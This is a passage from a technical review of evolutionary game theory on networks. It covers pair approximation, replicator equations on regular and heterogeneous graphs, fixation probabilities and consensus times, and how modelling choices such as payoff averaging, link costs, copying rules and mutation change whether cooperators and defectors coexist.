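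As on fixed networks, a threshold and a stable mixture appeared in the AGoS only after some generations. The threshold then moved towards 0 and the stable mixture towards 1. The outcome depended on how early they appeared. With $B = 1.2$, an average degree of 4 and half the population cooperating at the start, they took about 20 generations to appear when $\tau = 0.25$. By then the cooperators had fallen below the threshold, and they died out. When $\tau = 0.35$, the threshold and stable mixture appeared after about six generations, and cooperation took over.

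Degree variance grew during these runs and was largest near the boundary between full cooperation and full defection. With an average degree of 8, it reached about 266 (a standardised variance of about 4), well above that of a Barabási-Albert network. Populations that can change their ties may therefore make their own networks more heterogeneous.

Whether changing ties helps cooperators depends on who controls the links. With $B = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the average gradient of selection (AGoS) had a threshold and a stable mixture when $\beta_r$ was below about 0.1, but was negative everywhere when $\beta_r$ was larger. Disputes arise when a cooperator wants to leave a defector who wants to keep the link. Defectors usually earn more in the early generations, so if payoffs settle the dispute, the cooperators cannot leave.

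## What can be derived mathematically

Simulations measure which way a population moves, but only for the networks and payoffs simulated. Theorists have derived more general results about the game that a population on a network effectively plays and about how long a mixture of strategies lasts. Most of these results assume weak selection, with $\beta$ close to zero.

### The effective game when degrees are equal

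An exact description of 1,000 individuals must cover $2^{1000}$ possible arrangements of strategies. Pair approximation tracks only two quantities: the fraction of cooperators $x$, and the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. It assumes an infinite population without short loops, where everyone has the same degree $k$, and it ignores any further correlation between individuals two links apart. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) uses it to derive an equation for games on regular graphs with $k$ of at least 3.

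Weak selection makes the problem solvable because the two quantities change at very different speeds. The fraction of cooperators drifts slowly, since payoffs hardly matter. Clustering settles quickly, because every act of copying gives two neighbours the same strategy. At each value of $x$, the chance that a neighbour cooperates therefore has time to reach its steady value:

$$q_{C|C} = \frac{(k-2)x+1}{k-1}, \qquad q_{C|D} = \frac{(k-2)x}{k-1}$$

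The left-hand formula gives the fraction of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate, and the right-hand formula gives the same fraction for a defector. If each individual has four links and half the population cooperates, the fractions are two thirds and one third.

This is enough to work out who earns more under the Fermi rule, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call pairwise comparison. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, the cooperator has on average two cooperators among its three other neighbours. The defector has the cooperator on this link and on average one more among its other three, so both have two cooperating neighbours. Their numbers are equal at every $x$ and every degree. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore $-k(B-1)$, which is negative for any $B$ above 1. Clustering only offsets the disadvantage that cooperators have in a random arrangement, so defection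 wins.

Another common rule is death-birth updating. A random individual gives up its place, and its neighbours compete to fill it with chances that rise with their payoffs. The competitors are now neighbours of the same vacant place, so they need not be neighbours of each other. Each has three other neighbours, of whom two cooperate if the competitor is a cooperator and one if it is a defector. The cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour on average, again at every $x$, and its lead is

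$$B - k(B-1)$$

With $k = 4$ this equals $4 - 3B$, so cooperation takes over if $B < 4/3$. In terms of the benefit $b = B$ and the cost $c = B - 1$, the condition is $b/c > k$. Under a third rule, in which the individual may also keep its own strategy, the condition is $b/c > k+2$, or $B < 1.2$ when $k = 4$.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's general result covers any two-person game. A regular graph changes the payoffs by a single number $h$, which a cooperator gains when it meets a defector and a defector loses when it meets a cooperator. For pairwise comparison and death-birth updating, the number is

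$$h_{\text{PC}} = \frac{R+S-T-P}{k-2}, \qquad h_{\text{DB}} = \frac{(k+1)R+S-T-(k+1)P}{(k+1)(k-2)}$$

The population then follows the ordinary replicator equation with the transformed payoffs:

$$x' = x(1-x)\,[\,x(R-T+h)+(1-x)(S-P+h)\,]$$

As $k$ grows, $h$ shrinks towards zero and the population behaves like a well-mixed one. The outcomes below are for $k = 4$. The stag hunt payoffs are $R=5$, $S=0$, $T=3$ and $P=4$.

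| Game | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, $B = 1.01$ | Defection | Defection | Cooperation |
| Snowdrift, benefit 4, cost 2 | Mixture, 67% cooperate | Mixture, 83% | Cooperation |
| Snowdrift, benefit 1, cost 0.8 | Mixture, 33% cooperate | Mixture, 17% | Mixture, 70% |
| Stag hunt | Threshold at 67% | Threshold at 83% | Threshold at 63% |

Under pairwise comparison, the graph raises cooperation in the snowdrift game when $b/c$ is above 3/2 and lowers it when $b/c$ is below 3/2, whatever the degree. Ohtsuki and Nowak's result for $b/c$ below 3/2 agrees with Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli's 2004 simulations, in which spatial structure often inhibited cooperation. The strategies still coexist in this range, but with fewer cooperators.

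### Why weak selection does not produce the simulated mixture

The term $h$ shifts $R-T$ and $S-P$ by the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma with parameter $B$, both differences equal $-(B-1)$, so they stay equal after the shift. Defectors take over if both are negative, and cooperators take over if both are positive. The equation therefore allows neither a stable mixture nor a threshold under any of the three rules, and it cannot reproduce the coexistence that Pinheiro and colleagues simulated on homogeneous networks.

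Other prisoner's dilemmas can become either coordination or coexistence games. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples for death-birth updating on a graph where each node has three links.

| $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | $h$ | $R-T+h$ | $S-P+h$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Stable mixture at 1/2 |
| 15 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 | −5 | Threshold at 5/7 |

Both rows use the same network and rule and differ only in their payoffs, so equal degrees do not always lead to coexistence.

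Suppose half the population cooperates, each individual has four links, and the clusters are those produced by random copying. If neighbours are treated as independent, the cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than the defector on 35 per cent of the links between them, the same number on 33 per cent, and fewer on 32 per cent. With $B = 1.01$ and $\beta = 10$, gains and losses nearly cancel, and the defector's small advantage on links where the numbers are equal makes the gradient slightly negative. Stronger selection must therefore change the clusters before cooperators can gain.

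They do change when $\beta$ is large enough for payoffs to determine which clusters survive. In the simulations at $B = 1.01$, the mixture appeared only when $\beta$ was above 0.3.

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), a review of the mathematics, illustrates the effect of selection strength $\beta$ with the weaker dilemma ($T = 1.7$, $R = 1$, $S = P = 0$) under death-birth updating on a lattice of 10,000 individuals. At $\beta = 0.01$, the pattern resembled random drift and the population soon settled on one strategy. At $\beta = 0.1$, both strategies persisted, and the fraction of cooperators fluctuated around a steady level.

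Theory for that second case is much less developed. Versions of pair approximation exist for strong selection, but Wang, Li and Szolnoki note that these lack concise formulas and are not exact. The time needed for exact calculation grows exponentially with population size, except on special networks such as stars. On a star with six nodes, for example, the leaves are interchangeable, so the 64 possible arrangements of two strategies reduce to 12.

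Even weak selection can stabilise a mixture of three strategies. Ohtsuki and Nowak studied a rock-paper-scissors game whose cycles grow in a well-mixed population until two strategies disappear. On a graph where every node has three links, the mixture became stable under death-birth updating but remained unstable under pairwise comparison. *Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks* (2010) cites an earlier finding that unequal degrees help all three strategies survive when strategies replace one another at constant rates.

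### Mixed individuals and mixed populations

In all these models, each individual uses one strategy at a time. In another family, each node holds a subpopulation or, equivalently, an individual who cooperates with some probability, and that probability follows its own replicator equation. Mocenni, Moraes and Santos (*On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States*, 2026) studied resting points of this model at which some nodes mix the two strategies and others use only one. If any two mixing nodes are neighbours, the resting point is generically unstable.

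Suppose two linked nodes play the snowdrift game, and each cooperates with the probability that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If one starts to cooperate slightly more, the other does better by cooperating less, which gives the first a reason to cooperate still more. This continues until one always cooperates and the other always defects.

Both strategies survive in the pair, one at each node. Cooperators and defectors can therefore coexist as a fixed division of the population, despite instability at the level of the individual.

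### The effective game when degrees vary

Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their equation would extend to many networks with unequal degrees. Earlier simulations on random and scale-free networks had supported the rule $b/c > k$, with the average degree in place of $k$. Later work has shown that the average degree alone does not determine the threshold for $b/c$.

*Replicator dynamics on heterogeneous networks* (2025) gives a replicator equation for any number of strategies under pairwise comparison and weak selection. Its transformed payoffs depend on both the mean and the variance of the degrees. In two variants of the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few defectors cannot invade, when the average degree is low and the variance is high. On a regular graph, pairwise comparison never makes full cooperation evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's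 dilemma with parameter $B$. The equation's trajectories agreed well with simulations on nearly regular, exponential and scale-free networks.

The equation describes short-run behaviour, so it does not determine which strategy eventually takes over. Full cooperation can be stable whether or not full defection is. If both are stable, the population has a coordination threshold, as on the simulated Barabási-Albert networks. With two strategies, transformed payoffs of this kind allow at most one interior resting point, so the equation cannot produce a threshold and a stable mixture at the same time.

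*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) derives a replicator equation for networks in which degree can differ between communities but not within them. *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* derives similar equations for infinite populations whose links appear and disappear as individuals become active.

### When outside influences are frequent

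Individuals also change strategy for reasons unrelated to the game. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, let each updating individual switch strategy with probability $\mu$ whatever its payoff, and otherwise follow the Fermi rule. If $\mu$ is close to 1, strategies are almost independent of one another and about half the population cooperates at any time. The game then adds only a small correction, which Mittal et al. could calculate for any network.

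The regular case takes only a few lines. Consider a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours, and suppose that each of their other neighbours is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Their expected payoffs are

$$W_C = S + (k-1)\frac{R+S}{2}, \qquad W_D = T + (k-1)\frac{T+P}{2}$$

The cooperator is ahead if $(k-1)(R-P)$ is greater than $(k+1)(T-S)$. When degrees vary, the average degree of the two individuals in a comparison replaces $k$. The one who updates has the network's average degree $\bar{k}$ on average, and the neighbour it looks at has an average degree of $\bar{k}_{nn}$, which is larger because hubs are neighbours of many individuals. Cooperators therefore make up more than half the population, for $T > S$ and weak selection, if

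$$\frac{R-P}{T-S} > \frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{k}+\bar{k}_{nn}}{2}$$

On a random regular graph with four links each, $\kappa$ is 4 and the right side is 1.67. On a Barabási-Albert network of 1,000 individuals with the same average degree, $\bar{k}_{nn}$ is about 9 if the degrees of linked individuals are unrelated. That makes $\kappa$ about 6.5 and the right side about 1.36, so heterogeneity makes the condition easier to meet.

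No prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, however. The left side is less than 1 because $T > R > P > S$, while the right side is always greater than 1. With parameter $B$, the left side is $1/(2B-1)$, or 0.67 at $B = 1.25$. Defectors therefore remain the majority, though the network can reduce their share.

However, Mittal and colleagues found that cooperators could be in the majority in a prisoner's dilemma on sufficiently heterogeneous networks when outside influences were rare. More links per individual helped cooperators when outside influences were frequent, but fewer links generally helped when these influences were rare, except on relatively homogeneous networks. A mixture of strategies persists in both cases because outside influences keep reintroducing lost strategies. The condition determines which strategy is in the majority within that mixture, but not whether the game itself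 drives the population towards it.

### When a single cooperator can take over

Without mutation, everyone in a finite population of $N$ individuals eventually uses the same strategy, so theorists often calculate the probability that a single cooperator takes over, called the fixation probability. If payoffs have no effect, a cooperator in a random position has a fixation probability of $1/N$. Selection favours cooperation, in this sense, if it raises the probability above $1/N$.

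An individual's chance of spreading its strategy to everyone can differ widely from the average. When copying is random, this chance is proportional to the individual's degree. In a network of 1,000 individuals with an average degree of 4, it is 1.25 per cent for a hub with 50 links and 0.05 per cent for an individual with two. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that under weak selection, cooperators with more neighbours are also more likely to spread their strategy to everyone.

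In 2017, Benjamin Allen and colleagues used coalescent theory to find an exact condition for any network. When copying is random, a strategy can be traced backwards from an individual to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on. This path is a random walk on the network. If the paths of two individuals meet, both have the same strategy, so the times that pairs of walks take to meet determine how similar individuals are at different distances.

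Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, write the condition for death-birth updating in a form that shows how similarity enters. Let $s_n$ be the similarity, summed over the whole process, between an individual and someone $n$ random steps away. Selection favours cooperation if

$$b\,(s_1 - s_3) > c\,(s_0 - s_2)$$

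Competitors for a vacant place are two steps apart. Each pays a cost according to its own strategy, which gives the difference between $s_0$ and $s_2$. An individual receives benefits from neighbours one step away, while its competitor's neighbours are up to three steps away from the individual. For very large regular graphs, the condition reduces to $b/c > k$.

For the same average degree, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio on heterogeneous networks than on homogeneous ones. The simulations in which hubs promote cooperation use a different setting. Wang, Yi and colleagues average each individual's payoff over its links, so a hub earns no more merely because it plays more games. A leaf that cooperates with a hub of 50 links bears the same average cost as any other cooperator but raises the hub's average payoff by only $b/50$.

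Wang, Yi and colleagues found that the strength of ties can reverse the result. They made the strength of a link inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends. If an individual with two links is tied to a hub with 50 links and to another individual with two, the strengths are 1/100 and 1/4, so 96 per cent of its interaction is with the other low-degree individual. With these weights, heterogeneous networks needed a lower ratio than homogeneous ones. The team tested the weights on 30,000 random networks and 13 empirical ones. They used an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbouring strategies, and checked it against Allen and colleagues' exact solution and against simulations.

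Exact solutions become harder to compute as populations grow because they require a matrix with $N^2$ rows and $N^2$ columns. For 1,000 individuals, this matrix exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, according to Wang, Li and Szolnoki. The largest published case they found had about 5,000 individuals, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000.

Pair approximation can also include chance. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, calculated fixation probabilities for three strategies on random regular networks of up to 200 individuals. In a coordination game, each strategy resists a few invaders in an infinite, well-mixed population. On networks with a sufficiently low degree, only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself resisted invasion, because a cluster of mutants could displace any other strategy.

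### How long a mixture lasts without selection

A fixation probability carries no information about how long a takeover takes. The natural baseline for that is a population in which payoffs have no effect at all. Physicists call this the voter model: at each step a random individual copies a random neighbour. Vishal Sood and Sidney Redner showed in 2005 that, on networks where the degrees of linked individuals are unrelated, the time until everyone agrees scales as

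$$T \propto N\,\frac{\langle k\rangle^2}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

Here $\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree and $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the average squared degree. The fraction equals $1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the standardised variance of the degrees, so it is 1 on a regular graph and falls as degrees become more unequal.

The right side acts as an effective population size. If the two strategies start with equal shares, the average time is that size multiplied by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The Fermi rule with $\beta = 0$ takes twice as long because individuals copy with probability $1/2$. The estimates below are for 1,000 individuals with an average degree of 4.

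| Network | Effective size | Generations to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular graph | 1,000 | 1,390 |
| Erdős-Rényi graph | 800 | 1,110 |
| Grown network, random links | 730 | 1,010 |
| Barabási-Albert network | 440 | 620 |

Hubs more than halve the time because many individuals copy them, so fewer lineages compete. The estimates are somewhat too low for sparse networks, where clustering reduces the number of links on which a strategy can change. At degree 4, pair approximation predicts two thirds as many such links as in a random arrangement. This lengthens the time on a random regular graph by roughly half, to about 2,000 generations.

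By these figures, a population that is still mixed after 100 generations, the length of the runs used for the 2012 gradient curves, may only be drifting. Drift alone would leave fewer than one in a hundred populations of this size mixed on a random regular graph after 10,000 generations. The mixtures that Pinheiro and colleagues observed after that long on homogeneous networks therefore required a pull back toward a mixed state.

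### How long a mixture lasts with a restoring pull

A pull towards a mixture changes how time depends on population size. Take the snowdrift game with benefit 4 and cost 2 in a well-mixed population, with payoffs averaged over games. The mixture is at 2/3, and the easier way out is upwards, to full cooperation. Cooperators earn less than defectors above 2/3, so each step up is less likely than a step down by a factor of $e^{-\beta(W_D-W_C)}$. Multiplying these factors from the mixture to full cooperation gives the main term in the waiting time:

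$$e^{\beta N/6}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 individuals, this term is about 17 million. With 2,000 it is about 300 trillion, whereas under pure drift doubling the population only doubles the time. If $\beta N$ is small, the term is close to 1 and the pull makes little difference. The same stable mixture can therefore be practically permanent in a large population but barely noticeable in a small one or under very weak selection.

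This calculation is not exact on a homogeneous network, where payoffs depend on how the strategies are arranged as well as on $x$. It still explains why such a mixture can last longer than any simulation once selection is strong enough to create one. Near a coordination threshold, the population faces no comparable barrier and usually reaches one strategy much sooner than it would by drift.

### Settling without imitation, and networks that change

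The structure of a network also affects how quickly individuals settle when they do not imitate. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025), each individual chooses the strategy that would earn it the most, given its neighbours' current choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would defect. In coordination games, the time to reach a state in which nobody wants to change rose with the average path length, the typical number of links separating two individuals. In anti-coordination games, where individuals earn more by differing from their neighbours, this time fell as the average path length increased.

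Even in a coordination game, a population here can settle without everyone using the same strategy. Xia and colleagues analysed a chain of hubs, each with its own leaves. Suppose there are five hubs with four leaves each, plus one extra leaf on the hub at each end. If individuals prefer a strategy whenever more than half their neighbours use it, each hub and its leaves can settle on either strategy regardless of the neighbouring hubs. This gives $2^5 = 32$ resting states, of which only two are uniform. Imitation with occasional mistakes would eventually break up the other 30, but they persist if individuals always choose their best reply.

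Xia and colleagues counted the resting states on networks of 30 individuals with an average degree of 4 and found fewer when degrees were more unequal, in both kinds of game. They attribute this to hubs, whose choices their neighbours follow or oppose.

How fast a strategy spreads can affect whether cooperation takes over if the network keeps changing. In a temporal network, different links are active at different times, so a strategy has limited time to spread through each subnetwork. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, found that heterogeneity can promote cooperation on such networks, although earlier findings suggested that it hinders cooperation on static ones. They attribute this to a lone cooperator needing less time to convert everyone within highly heterogeneous subnetworks.

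## Modelling choices that weaken or remove the difference

The contrast between homogeneous and heterogeneous networks comes from simulations in which individuals add up the payoffs from all their links, lose no payoff for keeping a link, copy others by the Fermi rule and never change strategy at random. Researchers have changed each of these assumptions, and most of the changes affect hubs more than individuals on a regular network. Several stop hubs from helping cooperation but do not produce a mixture of strategies.

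### Adding payoffs or averaging them

If modellers divide each individual's total payoff by the number of games it plays, a cooperating hub earns at most 1, like any other cooperator.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) compared summed and averaged payoffs on lattices and Barabási-Albert networks. When everyone has the same number of links, averaging has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. On random regular graphs at $B = 1.01$, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco found a stable mixture only when $\beta$ was above 0.3. With four links each and $\beta = 1$, averaging would lower the effective $\beta$ to 0.25 and so remove the mixture.

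On heterogeneous networks, averaging payoffs changes who earns more. Take $B = 1.25$ and a defecting leaf with two links, whose only cooperating neighbour is a hub with 50 links. When payoffs add up, the hub earns more than the leaf once 12 of its neighbours cooperate. When payoffs are averaged, the leaf earns 0.625 and the hub needs 36 cooperating neighbours to earn more. If the leaf's other neighbour also cooperates, the leaf earns 1.25, which is more than the hub can earn.

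Maciejewski and colleagues attribute the result to payoff averaging, which makes individuals play different games. On a star with many leaves, a cooperating leaf barely raises the hub's average payoff, while a cooperating hub gives every leaf the full benefit at a small cost per leaf. Most individuals are leaves, so most of the population faces a much harsher dilemma. Under weak selection, averaging eliminated the star's ability to support cooperation.

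Coordination can persist even when cooperation is lost. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama, 2017) calculates the AGoS under both payoff schemes for 1,000 individuals with an average degree of 4. On Barabási-Albert networks with $B = 1.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, averaging moved the threshold $x_L$ from 0.402 to 0.917. The network still drives the population to a single strategy, now usually defection. Of the runs that started with 80 per cent cooperators, about four in five ended in full defection and the rest in full cooperation. Chance plays a large part here, because with averaged payoffs and $\beta = 0.1$ an individual copies a neighbour who earns 1 more with a probability of only 0.525.

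On homogeneous random networks with $B = 1.005$ and $\beta = 10$, averaging moved the stable mixture only from 0.578 to 0.598. The difference between coexistence and coordination therefore remained in this comparison, although the two types of network again had different values of $B$ and $\beta$.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, mixed the two schemes by setting each individual's payoff to $w$ times its total plus $1-w$ times its average. They used the weaker dilemma with temptation $b$. When $w = 1$, cooperators dominated for every $b$ between 1 and 2. When $w = 0$, they practically died out above $b = 1.2$, much as they do on regular graphs. Cooperation declined continuously as $w$ fell from 1 to 0, and where both strategies persisted, their shares fluctuated strongly.

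At $b = 1.5$, hubs remained mostly cooperative almost until $w$ reached 0, which is longer than the overall level of cooperation suggests. A small weight on total payoff is enough to keep them ahead. With $w = 0.1$, a cooperating hub with 50 links, half of them to cooperators, scores 2.95, while a defecting leaf with one cooperating neighbour out of two scores 0.83. However, hubs changed strategy far more often when $w$ was small. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperation fails because cooperators occupy the hubs most of the time but cannot hold them permanently.

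Adding up payoffs is plausible when each contact brings a separate gain, such as a sale, and averaging is plausible when people judge a strategy by how well it does per encounter. Maciejewski and colleagues argue for adding because everyone then plays the same game, which makes different heterogeneous networks comparable. They also question whether a hub has time to play with all its neighbours between updates. In another model, individuals either start one game with a random neighbour or reconsider their strategy, and the payoff of anyone who copies a neighbour is reset to zero.

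Heterogeneous networks supported more cooperation than lattices when individuals played few games per update, but the difference almost disappeared when they played many. Payoffs had become unequal on the lattice too, because individuals who went a long time without copying anyone accumulated large totals. Individuals with equal degree can therefore differ in influence if payoffs accumulate over time.

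Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, removed the hubs' extra games by having the two individuals in each comparison play only one game each, with a random neighbour. With 10,000 individuals and $\beta = 1$, random regular networks, grown networks with random links and Barabási-Albert networks all switched rapidly from full cooperation to full defection as the cost of cooperating rose. Cooperation was slightly more successful on the random regular networks and least successful on the scale-free ones, so neither part of the usual contrast between homogeneous and heterogeneous networks remained.

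The switch came when the cost was about $1/(k-1)$ of the benefit, where $k$ is the average degree. For $k = 4$ this is $B = 1.5$, which is surprisingly favourable to cooperators. Cooperators died out on Hauert and Szabó's square lattice at $B = 1.02$, and pair approximation predicts that defection wins under this copying rule whatever the cost when selection is weak. This conflict makes the ranking of the networks less secure, although the ranking fits the general finding that hubs lose their advantage when playing more games does not earn them more.

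### A price for each link

Adding up payoffs helps hubs only if a typical link yields a positive payoff. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted a fixed cost $h$ from every payoff in the weaker dilemma. This leaves the game unchanged in a well-mixed population or on a regular network, because everyone loses the same amount, but on a heterogeneous network hubs lose the most because they have the most links.

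Masuda simulated 5,000 individuals with an average degree of 8, and the effect of $h$ on Barabási-Albert networks fell into three ranges.

| Cost per link | What happened on Barabási-Albert networks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs spread cooperation, as in the standard model |
| 0.24 to about 2 | The hubs' advantage shrank and then disappeared |
| Above about 2 | Individuals with few links kept their initial strategies for very long periods |

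Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 links, half of them to cooperators, and the temptation to defect is 1.4. A defecting leaf has four links, and the hub is its only cooperating neighbour. When $h$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the hub's payoff falls from 10 to −5 and the leaf's from 0.2 to −1, so the hub becomes more likely to copy the leaf. In the simulations, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for temptations up to 1.4 at $h = 0.3$ and up to 1.1 at $h = 0.6$, and they had no advantage at $h = 1$.

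When links are very costly, both strategies survive, but the population doesn't tend towards any particular mixture. Leaves lose less than hubs whatever their strategy, so they rarely copy anyone. After 5,000 generations, about half the population still cooperated because half had cooperated at the start. Some of these initial strategies lasted more than 300,000 generations.

Setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0 assumes that a link between two defectors has no effect on either's payoff. Masuda's result shows that this assumption is substantive on a heterogeneous network. Defenders of the standard model can reply that people would drop links that bring them a net loss, and Masuda acknowledges that his simulated networks are fixed. He suggests that such links still matter where people have little choice about taking part, as in environmental problems and political conflicts.

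In the distributed dilemma of Pacheco and colleagues, each cooperator splits one fixed contribution among all its games. This strengthens the hubs and almost eliminates the threshold on scale-free networks. For example, suppose that $F = 1.25$, a harsh dilemma with $B = 2.5$, and that a cooperating hub has 50 links, half of them to cooperating leaves with two links each. In the ordinary game the hub earns −3.1, and a defecting leaf with no other cooperating neighbour earns 0.6. When cooperators split their contributions, the hub contributes only 1 in total but benefits from half of each cooperating leaf's contribution. The hub then earns 7.4, and the defecting leaf earns 0.01.

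Sharing the contribution helped cooperators only moderately on networks grown with random links, where the largest hubs are much smaller. Pacheco and colleagues justify this assumption with cases where the act of giving matters more than the amount, such as a celebrity's donation to charity. Much of the hubs' effect therefore depends on whether they give the same amount to each partner or the same amount in total, which is an empirical question.

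### Copying rules

To find out how much the rule for changing strategy matters on networks, Roca and colleagues compared several rules over a wide range of $S$ and $T$, with $R = 1$ and $P = 0$. Under the replicator rule, an individual looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Under unconditional imitation, an individual always copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour earns more. Under best response, individuals choose the strategy that would earn them the most instead of copying a neighbour, as in the model by Xia and colleagues.

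| Rule | Effect of increasing degree variance |
|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Much more cooperation in snowdrift games, a weaker effect in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt |
| Unconditional imitation | More cooperation in snowdrift games, less in stag hunts, and a peak on Erdős-Rényi graphs in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Best response | Almost none |

Hubs have no influence in the prisoner's dilemma under best response, because everyone defects whatever their neighbours do.

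Roca and colleagues attribute the weak effect in the prisoner's dilemma to the sign of $S$. If $S$ is positive, a cooperating hub gains from every neighbour, cooperating or defecting. If $S$ is negative, each defecting neighbour lowers the hub's payoff, which produces the coordination threshold on Barabási-Albert networks. In harsher dilemmas this threshold is above one half, so runs that all start with half the population cooperating show little effect.

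Pockets of defectors kept scale-free networks from reaching full cooperation in the 2007 simulations of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, and rules that forbid copying a lower-scoring neighbour can have the same effect. Szolnoki and colleagues used such a rule with summed payoffs, and found that individuals with many or moderately many links practically never changed strategy once the population had settled. A single hub could delay settling for a long time. In one run with $b = 1.5$, the last defecting hub switched only after about 16,000 generations, and cooperation then rose quickly as its neighbours followed.

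The timing of updates matters less. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance found a game on a lattice in which cooperation disappeared when individuals updated one at a time instead of all together. Roca and colleagues found that timing had almost no effect under the replicator rule. Under unconditional imitation, it mattered mostly in snowdrift games with a high temptation, a region that includes Huberman and Glance's game. Pacheco and colleagues report that their results hold for both kinds of timing and for populations above 500.

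### Topological traps

Unconditional imitation can also freeze the strategies on a homogeneous network. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) compared a lattice and a random regular graph, each with 10,000 individuals and eight links per individual. All individuals updated their strategies simultaneously at each of 100 steps, in the weaker dilemma with temptation $T$. He ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and classified the surviving clusters of cooperators by shape.

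On the lattice, the fraction of cooperators fell from 0.43 at $T = 1.60$ to 0.21 at $T = 1.65$ and about 0.0002 at $T = 1.67$. All the cooperators that remained above this point were in solid rectangles at least three by three. In a three-by-three block, the central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside the block touches three cooperators and earns $3T$.

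The block grows if $3T$ is below 5, because defectors then copy the cooperators at its sides. It shrinks only if $3T$ is above 8, because until then every cooperator in the block touches the centre and copies it. For $5/3 < T < 8/3$, the block neither grows nor shrinks.

Cooperation began to collapse before $T$ reached 5/3, although rectangular blocks could still grow. Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to the irregular clusters, which had been the main starting points for growth but stopped expanding at about $T = 1.6$. Few random starting arrangements contained a suitable rectangle, so cooperators did not spread across the lattice in the time available.

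A random regular graph contains no such blocks. Cooperation declined from about 0.92 at $T = 1.10$ to 0.19 at $T = 1.45$, and to roughly 0.001 above 1.55. Most of the surviving clusters were stars, each made up of a cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours, or pairs of linked centres with fourteen leaves in total. A centre earns 8, and each leaf earns 1 but copies the centre because it is the leaf's highest-earning neighbour. A star is stable for any $T$ below 8 if no other cooperators are nearby.

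These clusters let both strategies survive without the restoring pull that defines coexistence. They also depend on a rule that always picks the best neighbour. Under the Fermi rule with $\beta = 1$ and $T = 1.8$, a leaf would compare itself with one of its seven defecting neighbours in seven of every eight updates. Each defector earns 1.8, so the leaf would switch to defection with a probability of about 0.6 per update, and the star would soon break up.

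### Occasional random changes of strategy

Mutation has the opposite effect to freezing. Suppose each updating individual flips its strategy with probability $m$ after it has had the chance to copy. Without copying, the gradient would be $m(1-2x)$, which pulls the population towards an equal mixture.

Ichinose and colleagues added this effect to the AGoS. With $m = 0.01$, about ten individuals in a population of 1,000 switch strategy per generation. The simulated level of cooperation fell from 0.58 to 0.41 on homogeneous random networks and from 0.55 to 0.28 on the square lattice, but the two strategies still coexisted.

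On Barabási-Albert networks, the threshold rose with the mutation rate $m$ and disappeared at $m = 0.01$, leaving a single stable mixture with 14 per cent cooperators. Mutation had thus turned coordination into coexistence and removed the qualitative difference between the two types of network. Ichinose and colleagues attribute this to the loss of cooperating hubs. Each hub updates about once per generation, so at $m = 0.01$ a mutation changes its strategy about once every 100 generations.

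The simulations and the gradient gave different levels of remaining cooperation. The simulated average settled at about 0.475, whether the runs began with 20 or 80 per cent cooperators. This average over 500 runs does not establish that each population stays near one half, because some populations could mostly cooperate while others mostly defect. Even without mutation, the gradient predicted outcomes imperfectly. Of 500 runs that started with 20 per cent cooperators, half the threshold value, 93 ended in full cooperation.

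The disappearance of the threshold reverses an earlier result by Ichinose and colleagues, in which cooperation could still take over on Barabási-Albert networks at $m = 0.01$. The results probably differ because the earlier gradient left out the direct effect of mutation and the earlier work used selection 100 times stronger on these networks, which helps hubs keep their neighbours.

Pacheco and colleagues report that their results are robust to a small number of mutations per time step. This is compatible with the later findings, in which the threshold remains at lower mutation rates. Under heavy mutation, strategies coexist partly because random changes keep supplying the rarer one, as with the frequent outside influences that Mittal and colleagues studied.

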